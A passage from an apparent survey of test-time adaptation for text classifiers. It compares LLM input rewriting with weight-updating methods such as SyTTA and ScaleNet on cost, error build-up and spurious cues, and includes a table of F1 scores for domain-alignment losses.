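| Adversarial alignment | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| Distribution matching | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| Alignment and matching | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the frozen model knows little about the target field and can hurt when it already knows a lot. That is plausible, but the financial test set has only 93 texts, and all columns except 8B come from a single run. FinBERT's gain of 0.076 from the contrastive loss amounts to about seven texts.

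The starting points are also strange, because the smallest model began below 0.38, the macro F1 from labelling every financial text positive. The largest model stayed close to 0.38 in every row, but it reached 0.944 when it adapted to SST-2 before financial news. The order of training made more difference there than any choice of loss.

### Choosing between the two routes

The choice between the two approaches often depends on access to the model. SyTTA and ScaleNet need the model's weights and enough memory for gradients, so they cannot be used with models that a company offers only through an API. Rewriting needs only predicted labels from the classifier, if the developer combines them by vote. It also needs some source texts for the prompt, but six were enough on AdvCivil, where BERT reached 68.5% with six texts and 66.5% with 16. The rewriter also needs memory, about 16 gigabytes for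 the weights alone in an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

Rewriting the input is slow for a small classifier. Four constrained rewrites took 2.6 seconds per SST-5 sentence and 5.6 seconds per AdvCivil comment, compared with 2.2 and 5.0 for in-context rewriting. At 2.6 seconds each, the 20,632 SemEval tweets would take about 15 hours if processed one at a time. With BERT, the entropy rule of O'Brien and colleagues avoided rewriting 58% of inputs on average, and at that rate the tweets would take about six hours. Anti-CF took 15 milliseconds per question to adapt XLM-R, though on a different task and different hardware. The gap between rewriting and updating weights is probably much smaller for large language models, since updating them also takes a lot of compute. Xu, Yao and colleagues count one training pass per question for SyTTA, but they leave out the generation of the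 opening tokens and don't give the time in seconds.

Errors can build up only if updates carry over from one text to the next. ScaleNet prevents this by discarding its adapters after every prompt. SyTTA resets between fields, but all the questions in a field share the same updates, so a pattern in some of them can affect the answers to the rest. If the inputs were 200 tweets about one football club, the club's name could influence every label. A rewriter that handles each tweet separately cannot learn that association.

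Both approaches have more trouble with cues within a text. Constrained rewriting can remove a misleading style, such as slang that was absent from the classifier's training data, but its prompt requires keeping the words that cause other mistakes. After rewriting, a harmless comment that mentions a religion still mentions it, and a neutral tweet that contains "great" probably still does. Making a text sound like an Amazon review can even add phrases that the classifier wrongly associates with a label. Weight updates can in principle reduce a cue's influence, but neither SyTTA nor ScaleNet includes a test with a known cue.

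None of these studies tests both rewriting and weight updates on the same data. Song and colleagues compare rewriting only with other ways of altering the input, and the two weight-updating studies include no rewriting. Singh and Ortega come closest, having measured averaging over simple paraphrases on CivilComments with and without weight updates. One could compare the two approaches properly by testing the Amazon-trained BERT classifier on the SemEval tweets with rewriting, with weight updates, with both and with neither, using the same saved rewrites throughout. Running the tweets in topic order and again shuffled would show whether weight updates pick up temporary cues that rewriting avoids.
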